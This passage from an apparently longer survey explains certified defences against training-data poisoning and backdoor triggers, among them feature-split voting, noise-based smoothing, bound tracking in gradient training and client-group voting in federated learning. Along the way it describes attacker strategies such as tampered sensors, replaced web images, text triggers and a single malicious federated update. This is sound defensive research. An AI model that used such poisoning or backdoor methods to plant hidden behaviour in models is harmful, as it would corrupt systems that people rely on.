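| CIFAR-10 | Recognise an object | 1,024 pixels | 115 | 13 | 10 |
| MNIST | Recognise a digit | 784 pixels | 60 | 12 | 10 |
| Weather | Predict a temperature to within 3°C | 128 | 21 | 4 | 1 |
| Ames | Predict a house price to within 15% | 352 | 21 | 3 | 1 |

FPA had the larger median radius on all four datasets, although its certificates also cover changes to the training data. Two choices helped it. First, the CIFAR-10 and MNIST results use the run-off vote from the previous section. With a plain vote, the medians are 11 and 9, and the MNIST median is below randomized ablation's. Second, the FPA submodels for Weather and Ames were ensembles of decision trees, which usually do very well on tabular data. Randomized ablation used linear models because it needs a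 model that can learn from masked inputs, which generally rules out such trees. When FPA also used linear models, its medians fell to 3 on Weather and 2 on Ames, still above randomized ablation's 1. Being able to use trees is useful in practice, but this advantage is separate from that of splitting the features.

Larger radii came with some loss of accuracy, but at the median radius that randomized ablation reached, FPA was more accurate on every dataset. FPA also certified predictions much faster, because it evaluates each submodel once instead of running one model on 100,000 copies of the input. A CIFAR-10 prediction took 7 milliseconds instead of 5.4 seconds. However, training 115 submodels took about ten times as long as training the single model for randomized ablation.

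Some defences against stickers and other patches rely on the altered pixels being next to each other. For rectangles of 24 pixels on CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of one such method ranged from zero to 72.7%, depending on the rectangle's proportions. For another, BagCert, it ranged from 43.1% to 60.2%. FPA reached 41.6% for any 24 pixels, adjacent or not. A defender concerned only with a single sticker at test time would do better with BagCert, but neither patch defence protects the training data.

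Predictions for Weather and Ames are numbers, so FPA outputs the median of the submodels' predictions. Suppose the true temperature is 15°C and predictions between 12°C and 18°C are acceptable. Of 21 submodels, four predict more than 18°C and five predict less than 12°C. The median is the eleventh value in order, so to raise it above 18°C, an attacker needs eleven predictions above 18°C, which means changing seven more submodels. Lowering it below 12°C takes only six, so the certified radius is five.

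Hammoudeh and Lowd used these two datasets as stand-ins for data from many separate sources, and did not test FPA on a real sensor network. The features in Weather include the date, longitude and latitude, which an attacker could not change by heating a thermometer. A single thermometer might also feed several columns, such as the current reading and a daily average. A radius of four features could then cover fewer than four sensors, unless the defender assigns all the columns from one sensor to the same submodel.

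### Which features go together

The proof works for any fixed division of the features, so the defender can choose one that makes the submodels accurate. Every submodel needs enough information to vote correctly, because each wrong vote cancels out a correct one.

For images, the best division that Hammoudeh and Lowd found was strided partitioning, which is also one of the simplest. It numbers the pixels row by row and assigns them to the submodels in turn, so each submodel gets regularly spaced pixels from the whole image. With 25 submodels on CIFAR-10, each has about 41 pixels, and at a radius of eight this division certified 53.0% of predictions, compared with 42.5% for a random one. The largest gains over random division were 15.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11.9 on MNIST. With 115 submodels, the gain on CIFAR-10 shrank to at most 5.8 points, because each submodel has only about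 nine pixels, too few to cover an image evenly.

When pixels are dealt out to submodels in turn, the number of submodels has to suit the width of the image. In an image four pixels wide, three submodels give rows of 1-2-3-1, 2-3-1-2 and 3-1-2-3, which spreads each submodel's pixels around. With four submodels, every row is 1-2-3-4, so each submodel gets a single vertical line. This also happens with 32 submodels on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, and Hammoudeh and Lowd left such settings out of their results. Cutting the image into blocks was much worse than dividing the pixels at random, because neighbouring pixels contain mostly the same information and a submodel with a corner block gets nothing from the centre, where the object usually is.

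Columns in an ordinary table have no such layout. On the Weather dataset, assigning features to submodels in turn did better than assigning them at random with 11 submodels, worse with 21, and about the same with 31.

Dealing in order is safe here because the attacker in FPA's definition cannot add a column, although it would break DPA's certificate. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest choosing the division by how well it performs on validation data, which need not be clean if its changes resemble those in the test data. The certificate does not cover this choice, because it compares a clean model and an attacked model with the same division. An attacker who could influence the choice might change more votes than the radius allows for.

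Any division of the features also loses information about how they work together. Ice on a runway requires both cold and moisture. If one submodel has the thermometers and another has the humidity sensors, the first will predict ice on cold, dry nights and the second on warm, damp ones. In an extreme case, the label depends only on whether two switches are in the same position. Neither switch alone gives any information about the label, so submodels with only one switch would be guessing, and counting their votes would not help.

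With many submodels, most combinations of features are lost. If the defender divides the 128 Weather features at random among 21 submodels, only about 4% of all pairs end up together. A single model with all the features predicted 93% of temperatures to within 3°C, compared with 76% for the 21 submodels. Lost combinations probably explain part of that drop, though each submodel also has far fewer features. In DPA, by contrast, each submodel can combine all the features but has few examples to learn from.

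Hammoudeh and Lowd tried to recover some of these combinations by letting the submodels share features, using the proof behind Finite Aggregation. On CIFAR-10, sharing improved on a random division by up to 3.5 percentage points with 25 submodels, but by only 0.6 with 115. Finite Aggregation needs many small parts to copy into different training sets, and a dataset has far fewer columns than rows. With 115 submodels and 1,024 pixels, each pixel can go to at most eight submodels without leaving some parts empty. Strided partitioning without sharing was usually better for images. On the Weather data, sharing made the results depend less on the random division, but it certified slightly fewer predictions at the largest radii.

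Text does not come in columns, since the fifth word of one review has no particular connection with the fifth word of another. Pei, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *TextGuard*, split the words into groups instead. They divide each training text into shorter ones by group, train a classifier on each group's texts and let the classifiers vote. A trigger of a few words can then appear in only a few groups. They proved that a trigger below a certain length cannot change the prediction, even if it appears in both the training texts and the test input. Using more groups strengthens the guarantee but weakens the classifiers, since each one gets a smaller part of every text.

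### When the attacker can change labels

FPA splits the features, but every submodel trains on the same labels. In the airport example, a single flipped label could change all nine votes. The basic certificate therefore covers an attacker who rewrites two sensors' readings in every row, but not one who changes a single entry in the log of icy nights.

Hammoudeh and Lowd assume clean labels partly for simplicity and partly because earlier research commonly treats clean-label attacks as the stronger threat. But this assumption makes a certificate weaker because it leaves fewer attacks to cover, even though it may well be more worrying that someone can poison a model without changing the labels.

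Whether the assumption is realistic depends on where the labels come from. If airport staff inspect the runway and write the log themselves, tampering with a sensor does not affect the log. But if the task is to predict tomorrow's temperature at Charles de Gaulle from today's readings, each training label is the next day's reading from the same thermometer that someone may have heated. Falsifying that thermometer changes both a feature and the labels, so the basic certificate does not apply.

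In a supplement to the paper, Hammoudeh and Lowd extend the guarantee to attackers who change labels as well. The budget becomes

$$\left|(X \ominus X') \cup (x \ominus x')\right| + \left|Y \ominus Y'\right| \le r$$

where $Y \ominus Y'$ is the set of samples whose labels differ. An altered feature still uses one unit of the budget however many rows it affects, but altered labels count one by one. A radius of two would cover two features, two labels, or one of each. In the Charles de Gaulle example, false readings on two days would use three units, one for the feature and two for the labels. An attacker who falsified the thermometer for a month would be far beyond any radius in the table above.

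They give two ways to obtain this guarantee. The first divides both the samples and the features among the submodels, so that each label reaches only one submodel. A flipped label or an altered feature then changes at most one vote, and the radius is again half the vote margin. But each submodel has very little data to learn from. With 115 submodels on CIFAR-10, each would train on about nine pixels from each of 435 images, and together they would use less than 1% of the training data.

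The second way divides only the labels. Each submodel gets its own features from all the samples, but labels for only its own share of them. In the CIFAR-10 example, each submodel would have its nine pixels from all 50,000 images, with labels for about 435. The defender would need a learning method that can use unlabelled data, like the ones in Levine and Feizi's label-only variant of DPA. Using the extra rows does not reduce robustness, because the attacker may already alter a feature in every row. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested neither version, and note that which one gives larger radii depends on the application.

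Both proofs need a correction to how the defender assigns samples to submodels. In the paper, the assignment is a function of a sample's features and label, much like DPA's hash. But this attacker can alter one feature in every row. If the assignment depends on that feature, changing it could send every sample to a different submodel, so one falsified sensor could change all the votes. The assignment must not depend on anything the attacker can alter. The sample's row number would work, because the attacker cannot insert or delete rows in this setting. With that correction, the first version also limits the damage from a completely replaced image to one vote, since only one submodel trains on that row. The second version lacks this limit because every submodel uses some features from every row.

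### Columns from different parties

Separate columns can come from different organisations as well as from different sensors. A bank might improve its credit assessments by using purchase records that shops hold on the same customers. In vertical federated learning, the parties train a joint model on such data without sharing their columns with each other. Federated averaging, by contrast, is for participants who each hold complete rows.

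Tasneem (2026), in *Breaking Cross-View Associations*, found that a single malicious participant in this arrangement could corrupt its own features and greatly reduce the model's accuracy.

The clean-label assumption often suits this setting, because usually only one participant, the active party, holds the labels, while the passive parties hold only features (*VMask*, 2025). FPA's guarantee could cover dishonest passive parties, but not a dishonest active party, which could change every label.

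FPA can also give guarantees per party instead of per feature. If the defender gives all of one party's columns to the same submodel, that party can change only one vote, however many columns it holds. DPA can similarly keep all of one contributor's samples together. This works well when there are many parties, but with three, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only one party. Each submodel would also have to make useful predictions from one party's data alone. A shop's purchase records may be little use for predicting who will repay a loan until they are combined with the bank's records, which is the reason for training together.

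In a common design for vertical federated learning, each party uses its own part of the model to turn its columns into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The active party combines the embeddings to make a prediction, and all the parts train together. FPA's proof does not apply to such a model, because one party's false features can influence what every other part learns. In *FILTER*, Hu, Chen and Wang point out that defence is also harder because the central server does not control the whole model.

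No certified defence designed for this setting seems to have appeared since FPA was published at a conference in 2024. Researchers have instead proposed defences that they test against known attacks. Liu, Xie and colleagues had earlier tried, in *RVFR*, to recover clean features from corrupted ones. *VFLIP* (2024) describes how to detect embeddings that carry a trigger and remove the trigger's influence. In its experiments, attackers who adapted to the defence had to give up much of their success rate. *FILTER* and *Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) propose more defences of this kind. According to *General test-time backdoor detection in split neural network-based vertical federated learning* (2025), the few existing defences either did not consider the latest attacks or had limited effect.

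*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines DPA with random noise on the test input to give a single guarantee against changes to both the training data and the test input. This guarantee covers stickers, which DPA's own certificate does not. However, the method still divides the training data by rows, so it does not stop the sensor attacker.

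## Guarantees that also limit how far each sample is changed

DPA and bagging assume that a single poisoned sample can make a submodel predict anything. This is sensible for an attacker who replaces whole images, but some attackers only retouch existing ones, so lightly that a person checking the labels would notice nothing wrong. Such small edits may have little effect on training, so a certificate that accounts for their size can cover more poisoned samples. Its budget limits both how many samples the attacker changes and how much each one is changed.

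Several distances can measure how far a sample has moved. The ℓ0 distance counts the features that differ, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference in any one feature. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, an ℓ2 change of 1 can turn one pixel of an MNIST digit from black to white. It can also shift all 784 pixels by 1/28 each, which would be hard to see.

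### Adding noise to the whole training set

Randomized smoothing was first used to protect test inputs. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent answer, which a small change to the input cannot easily alter. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to training data. It adds Gaussian noise to every feature of every training sample and trains a model on the noisy dataset. It repeats this many times with fresh noise, then combines the models' predictions by vote.

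The noise hides small edits. If it typically moves each pixel by 0.5, a training set in which someone has shifted a few pixels by 0.1 produces almost the same range of noisy datasets as the original, so the vote can shift only a little. The prediction is safe as long as

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert_2^2} < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the attacker's change to sample $i$, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $p$, which must exceed one half, is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ converts this bound into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution.

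Suppose $\sigma$ is 1 and the winner has at least 90% of the vote. The radius is then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$, or 1.28. If the attacker changes each image by an ℓ2 distance of 1, the certificate covers only one image, because two such changes have a combined size of √2, or 1.41. If each change has a size of 0.1, the certificate covers 164 images.

RAB's guarantee sets one limit on the total change to the dataset, which the attacker can concentrate on one image or spread over all of them. It can therefore cover tiny edits to every image, which DPA and bagging cannot. But covering 100 times as many images, each changed by the same amount, takes ten times as much noise, which soon makes the images unrecognisable to the models.

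The guarantee also has two gaps. First, RAB adds no noise to the labels. It compares a model trained on the received data with one trained on the same data without the attacker's patterns, and any labels the attacker changed stay changed in both. Second, both models receive the same test input, including any trigger it carries. The certificate shows that planting the pattern in the training data did not change the prediction, but as with DPA, the trigger might still cause a misclassification.

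Weber and colleagues acknowledge that training many neural networks takes a lot of computation. They found an efficient algorithm for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input according to the most similar training samples. The algorithm calculates the outcome of the vote exactly, without drawing any noise.

### Random subsets with random flips

In RAB, every model trains on all the poisoned samples, so their changes add up. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) combines noise with bagging, so that each model trains on only a few of them. It draws a random subset of the training set and then changes each feature, with a fixed probability, to another randomly chosen value. It can treat the labels in the same way, and against backdoor attacks it also adds noise to the test input. The features must have a limited set of values, so Zhang and colleagues first rounded the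 data. The budget counts the poisoned samples and the features changed in each, with a changed label counting as one more feature.

Suppose an attacker turns one white pixel black in a black-and-white training image, and the defender randomly flips each pixel with a probability of 20%. That pixel is then white in 80% of noisy copies of the original image and 20% of noisy copies of the poisoned one. The two distributions overlap by 40%, so the attacker can change at most 60% of the votes from models whose training subset contains this image. The proof for plain bagging assumes that all of these votes change.

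To find how many votes the winner can lose overall, Zhang and colleagues use a standard result from statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. They group the possible noisy subsets by how much more likely each one is with clean data than with poisoned data. In the worst case, the winner's votes come from the subsets that poisoning makes rarer. One of their examples comes down to three groups:

| Group of noisy subsets | Probability with clean data | Probability with poisoned data |
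|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% |
| B | 50% | 50% |
| C | 10% | 40% |

Suppose the winner has 95% of the vote with clean data. In the worst case, those votes come from all of groups A and B and half of group C. With poisoned data, the same subsets have a total probability of 10% + 50% + 20% = 80%, so the winner still has a majority in a two-class task.

The next table gives certified accuracy on MNIST for subsets of 100 images, when the attacker can change one pixel in each poisoned image.

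| Poisoned share of the training set | Bagging | BagFlip, 10% flips | BagFlip, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.5% | 93.6% | 90.7% |
| 0.5% | 66.8% | 76.0% | 73.9% |
| 1% | 0% | 27.7% | 46.2% |
| 2% | 0% | 0% | 24.2% |

Against an attacker who can change the pixels without limit, the noise only weakens the guarantee on this dataset. With 0.53% of the images poisoned, bagging certified 61.5% of predictions, compared with 56.7% and 39.2% for the two versions of BagFlip. The benefit of a limit disappears quickly as the limit rises. At eight pixels per image, about 1% of an MNIST image, BagFlip with 20% flips had almost the same results as with no limit, and plain bagging did better.

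Backdoor attacks are harder to certify against because the attacker changes the test input too. In telling 0s from 1s, with one changed pixel per image, RAB certified 74.4% of predictions when no training images were poisoned and none when 1.5% were. BagFlip with 20% flips certified 96.5% of predictions when 1.5% of training images were poisoned and 84.6% when 3% were. But on the full CIFAR-10 dataset and on EMBER, a dataset about malicious and harmless programs, BagFlip's certified radius against backdoors was almost zero.

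*On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) had already described a method that adds random flips to the features, the labels and the test input, but it used the full training set instead of subsets. Zhang and colleagues estimate that certifying MNIST this way would take about 8,000 terabytes of memory, and the results they compare with come from only 100 training images. BagFlip's calculations for MNIST took two hours, and training its 1,000 models took 16 hours. The calculations would have taken 85 hours without a shortcut that leaves out subsets with improbably many poisoned samples.

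### A budget with four parts

Each of these methods has its own proof for one kind of noise and one kind of attacker. In October 2026, Rose and Oprea published a framework that covers many combinations of noise and attacker. The defender draws random subsets and can add noise to the features, the labels and the test input. The attacker has separate limits on the number of training samples changed, the largest feature change to any one of them, the label change, and the change to the test input. Several attackers considered in earlier work fit this description.

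| Attacker | Samples | Features of each sample | Labels | Test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In plain bagging | limited | unlimited | can change | fixed |
| In Rosenfeld's label-flip defence | limited | fixed | can change | fixed |
| In BagFlip | limited | a few can change | count as a feature | a few features can change |
| Buyer of expired domains | limited | unlimited | fixed | fixed |

RAB's single total does not fit the table exactly. To compare RAB with their own method, Rose and Oprea assume that the attacker changes $r$ samples by $\varepsilon$ each, which gives a total of $\varepsilon\sqrt{r}$.

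Rose and Oprea map out a robustness region rather than a single radius. This region is the set of all combinations of the four limits for which the prediction is safe. It can include combinations that allow many small edits and others that allow a few large ones.

The guarantee depends on how much the distribution of noisy subsets can change when the attacker uses the full budget. An f-divergence measures how different two probability distributions are. The simplest is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If this is at most $\tau$, the prediction is safe as long as the winning label's probability exceeds the runner-up's by more than $2\tau$, by the same reasoning as for bagging.

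Their worked example uses bagging with Gaussian noise. As before, the defender draws $s$ of the $n$ training samples for each model, and the attacker has poisoned $r$ of the $n$, now by an ℓ2 distance of at most $\varepsilon$ each. A subset may contain any number $j$ of poisoned samples, and the bound adds up all the possibilities:

$$\tau = \sum_{j=0}^{s} \binom{s}{j}\left(\frac{r}{n}\right)^{j}\left(1-\frac{r}{n}\right)^{s-j}\left[2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{j}}{2\sigma}\right)-1\right]$$

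The part before the square brackets is the probability that a subset contains exactly $j$ poisoned samples. The part inside them is the largest share of votes that $j$ such samples can change after noise is added, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\varepsilon$ is unlimited, the bracketed part equals 1 whenever $j$ is at least 1, and the sum becomes the probability of drawing at least one poisoned sample, as in plain bagging.

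The table below applies this formula to the 60,000 images of MNIST, with the subsets of 100 images and the noise level $\sigma = 0.5$ that Rose and Oprea used for that dataset. Its values are for a digit whose winning label leads the runner-up by 80 percentage points.

| Largest ℓ2 change to each poisoned image | Poisoned images covered |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 963 |
| 1 | 462 |
| 2 | 320 |
| Unlimited | 305 |

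Each row is a point on the edge of the robustness region. Limiting the change to 1 increases the number of images covered by half, while a limit of 2 adds only 15 images. The reason lies in the square brackets. If a subset contains one poisoned image, a change of 1 can alter at most 68% of the votes, but a change of 2 can alter up to 95%, which is almost as bad as having no limit. (These figures leave out the uncertainty from training a finite number of models.)

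The experiments on MNIST show the same pattern. Limiting the ℓ2 change to 1 gave a substantially larger certified radius than no limit, but a limit of 2 gave nearly the same certificate as no limit. More noise would hide larger changes, but it would also make the digits harder to recognise. Rose and Oprea conclude that it is better to use bagging without noise against large changes.

Their full method replaces total variation with hockey-stick divergences, which can give larger regions from the same votes. It reproduces the certificates of bagging and BagFlip exactly in the settings those methods cover, and also handles cases that BagFlip could not. BagFlip treats a label as another feature, so it can certify label changes only if the features have as many possible values as there are classes. It therefore cannot certify them for black-and-white images of the ten digits.

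#### Backdoors and label changes

If the attacker can also change the test input by $\varepsilon_{te}$, the term $\varepsilon\sqrt{j}$ in the formula becomes $\sqrt{\varepsilon^2 j + \varepsilon_{te}^2}$. The vote can then shift even in models trained without poisoned data. With a trigger of size 1 and no poisoned training images, the winner needs about 98% of the vote for the guarantee to hold at $\sigma = 0.5$, and about 84% at $\sigma = 1$. Rose and Oprea used noise levels of 0.75 and 1 in their backdoor experiments on MNIST.

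On MNIST-17, which contains only the digits 1 and 7, they allowed ℓ2 changes of up to 1 to both the poisoned training images and the test image. RAB's certified accuracy was trivial when more than 0.5% of the training data was poisoned, while their method certified over 45% of predictions with 2% poisoned.

The difference comes from drawing subsets. MNIST-17 has about 13,000 training images, so 0.5% of them is 65, and 65 changes of size 1 have a combined size of about 8. Even if all 10,000 models agreed, the vote would certify a radius of only about three times $\sigma$, so RAB would need noise with a standard deviation of almost 3 on pixels that range from 0 to 1. At 2% poisoning, a subset of 100 images contains only two poisoned ones on average, with a combined change of about 1.4.

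Adding noise to the labels worked less well. Rose and Oprea kept each label with a probability of 90% and otherwise changed it at random. This improved on plain bagging only for tasks with two classes. On MNIST-17, strong noise on both features and labels extended the certified radius to 3.5% of the training set. An image is still recognisable when many of its pixels are slightly off, but its label is a single value, and changing it can train the model on the wrong class.

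The framework covers only replacement, in which the attacker alters samples already in the training set but does not insert or delete any. A limit on change is hard to define for an inserted sample because it has no original to compare it with. The method also takes a lot of computation, using 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

### Removing the noise before training

Adding noise to the training images protects the vote but makes the images harder to learn from. *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) adds the noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures. Much of the attacker's faint pattern disappears along with the noise. The defender repeats this with fresh noise, trains a model each time and lets the models vote. The proof behind RAB still applies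 because it holds for any training procedure, and denoising can count as the first step of training. This assumes that the attacker has not tampered with the diffusion model.

Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 models on CIFAR-10, taking 15 seconds for each. Without an attack, the models' accuracy ranged from 92% down to 58%, depending on the amount of noise.

They also ran seven known clean-label attacks against the defence. One, Bullseye Polytope, succeeded every time when the attacker knew the pretrained model that the defender was adapting. Denoising with a little noise cut its success rate to 4% and lowered the model's accuracy only from 93.5% to 93.3%. Across all the attacks, the defence reduced success rates to between 0% and 16%. Even a single model trained on denoised images gave good protection in practice, although it has no certificate without a vote.

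The certificates cover much smaller attacks than these results might suggest. As in RAB, the budget is a total over all the images. If an attacker alters 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images, by an ℓ2 distance of 1 each, the combined ℓ2 distance is about 22. Even at the highest noise level that Hong and colleagues tested against these attacks, $\sigma = 1$, a unanimous vote of 10,000 models certifies a total of only about 3. The low success rates against larger attacks were therefore measured rather than certified, and a new attack might do better.

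### Bounding what ordinary training can produce

A different approach certifies a single model trained in nearly the usual way. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. For each batch of training data, the computer calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust every parameter to reduce the model's errors, and then adjusts the parameters slightly. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) adds a second calculation that tracks the lowest and highest value each parameter could have reached under any attack within the budget. After training, the method checks whether a prediction stays the same for all parameter values within those limits. If it does, the prediction has a certificate with no failure probability.

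For example, a model with one parameter, $w$, learns the average of ten labels, which are all 1. $w$ starts at 0, and each step moves it halfway to the average label. An attacker can change one label by up to 1, so the average can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1.

| Step | $w$ without an attack | Values an attacker can reach | Calculated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
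| 2 | 0.75 | 0.675 to 0.825 | 0.625 to 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.788 to 0.963 | 0.638 to 1.113 |

At the second step, the calculation combines the lowest possible starting value, 0.45, with the smallest possible increase, 0.175. But the increase is that small only if $w$ starts at 0.55, and it cannot start at both values. The limits are still valid because they contain every value the attacker can reach, but they also include unreachable values, and this excess grows with every step.

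In a real network, the same thing happens to thousands of parameters at once. Sosnin and colleagues therefore often need larger batches and fewer passes over the data than usual to get a useful guarantee. The limits also widen as networks get deeper, and the guarantees are weaker for tasks with more than two classes.

Their budget for a limited attacker sets how many samples the attacker can change and the largest change allowed to each sample's features and label. If the attacker can write samples freely, a single sample could have an enormous gradient, so the defender has to cap each sample's influence on the update. This cap is a small departure from ordinary training.

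The budget limits the number of poisoned samples in each batch, so a budget of 100 could allow thousands over the whole dataset. But the guarantee no longer holds if the attacker can get 101 into the same batch.

Sosnin and colleagues tested three main applications:

| Task | Part trained under attack | Examples of budgets tested |
|---|---|---|
| Predict household electricity use | Network with one hidden layer of 50 units | Small changes to 100 samples per batch, up to all 10,000 |
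| Detect disease in retinal scans | Last layers of a small image network, with 100 units | Small changes to the pixels or flipped labels in up to 600 of 6,000 images per batch |
| Predict steering angles from a car's camera | Last layers of a larger image network, with 100, 50 and 10 units | Small changes to 300 labels per batch |

In the second task, half of each batch showed a form of disease that the model had not seen before, and only those images could be poisoned. When the attacker could change every pixel in about 500 of these images by up to 0.02, certified accuracy fell to the model's level before it had seen any of the new images. With flipped labels, it fell to that level at about 600 images, or a fifth of the new images in each batch. Triggers were a bigger problem, because a change of 0.009 to the test image brought certified accuracy below 50% even with clean training data.

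On MNIST with flipped labels, the method beat Rosenfeld's randomized smoothing for small numbers of flips but never beat DPA. But DPA needed 3,000 models, while tracking the limits usually took less than twice as long as ordinary training. A defender with enough compute to train an ensemble would get a stronger guarantee from DPA, at least in this setting. Sosnin and colleagues' method is more useful for finding out how exposed an existing training procedure is.

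### Exact worst cases for small models

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, by some of the same researchers, removes the excess by treating training as a single problem instead of bounding each step separately. It describes every model update with equations and gives each sample a variable that is 1 if the attacker changes the sample and 0 otherwise. A general-purpose solver then looks for the changes that do the most damage to the trained model. In the one-parameter example, this would give the exact range an attacker can reach.

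The solver searches for increasingly damaging attacks while lowering an upper limit on the damage that any attack could do. Each attack it finds would work against that training procedure, and each upper limit is a valid certificate. When the damage from the worst attack found equals the upper limit, the defender knows the worst case exactly.

This takes so much computing that the experiments used only linear models.

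| Dataset | Training samples | Features | Attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | 80 | 4 | 8 samples replaced with anything |
| Halfmoons (artificial points) | 100 | 9 | Flipped labels |
| Diabetes (patient data) | 320 | 10 | 50 labels changed by up to 0.5 |

On Halfmoons, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst case only when fewer than six labels were flipped. With more flips, its certificate was still valid but not exact. On Diabetes, the worst attack made the training loss oscillate instead of settling. Interval methods like Sosnin and colleagues' gave a certified accuracy of 0% in all the classification settings, partly because these datasets are so small that each poisoned sample has a large influence.

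The answer is exact only for one random seed and one order of the data, and a poisoned sample must take the same place in its batch as the sample it replaces. At this scale, the method is mainly useful for checking how loose other certificates are and for finding strong attacks.

### When a limit on change is realistic

Limiting how far each sample is changed is most clearly justified for clean-label attacks that have to get past human reviewers. Hong and colleagues describe an attacker who takes an ordinary picture with a correct label and adds a pattern too faint for people to see. The definition of this attack includes a limit on the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance between the original and changed pictures.

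However, the distance is measured from the picture the attacker started with, which the attacker may also have chosen. The certificate shows that the prediction would have been the same if the attacker had contributed that picture without the pattern, but it does not cover the influence of the picture itself.

A change can also exceed the certified limit and still be too small for a reviewer to notice. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Shifting all of them by 8 of the 255 brightness levels is hard to notice, but amounts to an ℓ2 change of about 1.7. In their backdoor and label experiments on CIFAR-10, Rose and Oprea allowed a change of only 0.5.

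The limit fails when the attacker writes the sample. Someone who has bought an expired domain can replace a photograph with an entirely different one that still matches its caption. A reviewer would see nothing wrong, although almost every pixel has changed. The limit also fails for the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, which the attacker composed from scratch, and for services that learn from whatever their users submit. Against such attackers, only a limit on the number of samples makes sense, and noise on the features may lower accuracy without adding protection.

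A defender can sometimes enforce a limit instead of assuming it. For example, a weather service could reject any temperature that differs by more than 2°C from an estimate based on neighbouring stations. If the neighbouring stations' readings are genuine, someone with a hairdryer could then shift readings only within that range, but could do so every day. Ten years of daily readings, each off by 1°C, add up to an ℓ2 change of about 60°C, which is probably far more than RAB's single limit on total change allows. Sosnin and colleagues' method suits this attack better because it limits each sample separately and can allow changes to all of them, though the model must be small enough for the calculated limits to stay useful.

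## Guarantees per client: grouping participants and voting

The guarantees described so far apply to a training set that the defender holds. In federated learning, the server receives only updates from clients, so it cannot tell how many samples a client has altered. A per-client certificate therefore assumes a limit on the number of malicious clients but not on what each one does.

This attacker is stronger than one who poisons samples. As Cao and colleagues point out, a client can reproduce any data poisoning attack by sending the update that the poisoned data would have produced. It can also send updates that no ordinary training run would produce. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists other things a client controls, including its learning rate, its number of passes over the data and its training objective. Malicious clients can also coordinate.

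One malicious client can be enough to corrupt plain federated averaging. Suppose 1,000 clients have equal weight, and the 999 honest ones would raise some parameter by 0.02 on average. An attacker who can guess this and wants the parameter to fall by 0.5 sends an update of −520, which brings the average to about −0.5. In *CARVY-FL*, Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) simulated a backdoor attack on a single shared model with 100 clients. The attack succeeded almost every time with one to three malicious clients.

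### Groups fixed by user ID

FLCert, from Cao and colleagues, applies DPA's idea to clients. The server divides the clients into $N$ groups, trains a separate federated model within each group and takes a vote over the models' predictions. In the deterministic variant, FLCert-D, a hash of each client's user ID determines its group. IDs are fixed at registration, so a malicious client cannot move to another group.

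Each malicious client can change at most one model's vote, so the certified radius has the same form as DPA's:

$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{n_y - \left(n_z + \mathbb{1}[z < y]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

Here $n_y$ and $n_z$ are the votes for the winning label $y$ and the runner-up $z$, and the last term is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie. If 380 of 500 models classify a digit as 7, 60 classify it as 1, and the label 1 would win a tie, the radius is (380 − 60 − 1)/2, rounded down to 159 clients.

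A client that turns malicious keeps its ID and its group, so it counts only once, unlike a replaced image in DPA. A newly registered fake client also counts once.

Like DPA's proof, this one holds only if training is repeatable. That is easier to achieve in a simulation than with real phones, where the result also depends on which phones are online in each round.

In the main example, 1,000 clients share the MNIST training images evenly and form 500 groups. With 100 malicious clients, certified accuracy is 81%. Those clients hold about 6,000 images, a tenth of the training set, whereas DPA with 1,200 parts can certify a prediction against at most 600 inserted images. When the clients have uneven mixtures of digits, as real users probably would, certified accuracy falls to 74%.

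Hashing also makes the groups uneven in size. With 1,000 clients and 500 groups, on average one group in seven would get no clients, and the models for these groups would add nothing useful to the vote.

Cao and colleagues calculated these accuracies from training runs without an attack. An image that starts with a lead of 200 votes keeps its label against 100 malicious clients, but those clients could reduce its lead to zero. The server would then have only the reduced lead to calculate from and could not certify the image. To guarantee that it could still certify the image against 100 malicious clients after such an attack, the server would need an original lead of 400 votes.

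Training 500 models need not mean more work for the clients. Cao and colleagues compared FLCert with a single shared model that trains for 1,000 rounds, each with a tenth of the clients, so a client takes part in about 100 rounds. When every group trained for 100 rounds with all its clients, FLCert-D's certified accuracy against 100 malicious clients was 73%, compared with 74% for much longer training. Making predictions takes more computation than with a single model, because each prediction requires running all 500 models.

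As with DPA, the certificate applies to one exact test input. Cao and colleagues also calculated certified accuracy for images with a trigger and got similar results, because a small trigger rarely fools a model trained on clean data. *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (2024) certifies against the trigger itself, for models that classify graphs. It splits the test graph into subgraphs, classifies each one and takes a vote. This guarantee holds for any number of malicious clients, but only if the trigger stays within a set limit.

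FLCert also relies on an honest server. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) addresses dishonest servers with a cryptographic proof that the server combined the clients' updates according to the published rule. This proof does not show that malicious clients left the predictions unchanged.

### Random groups

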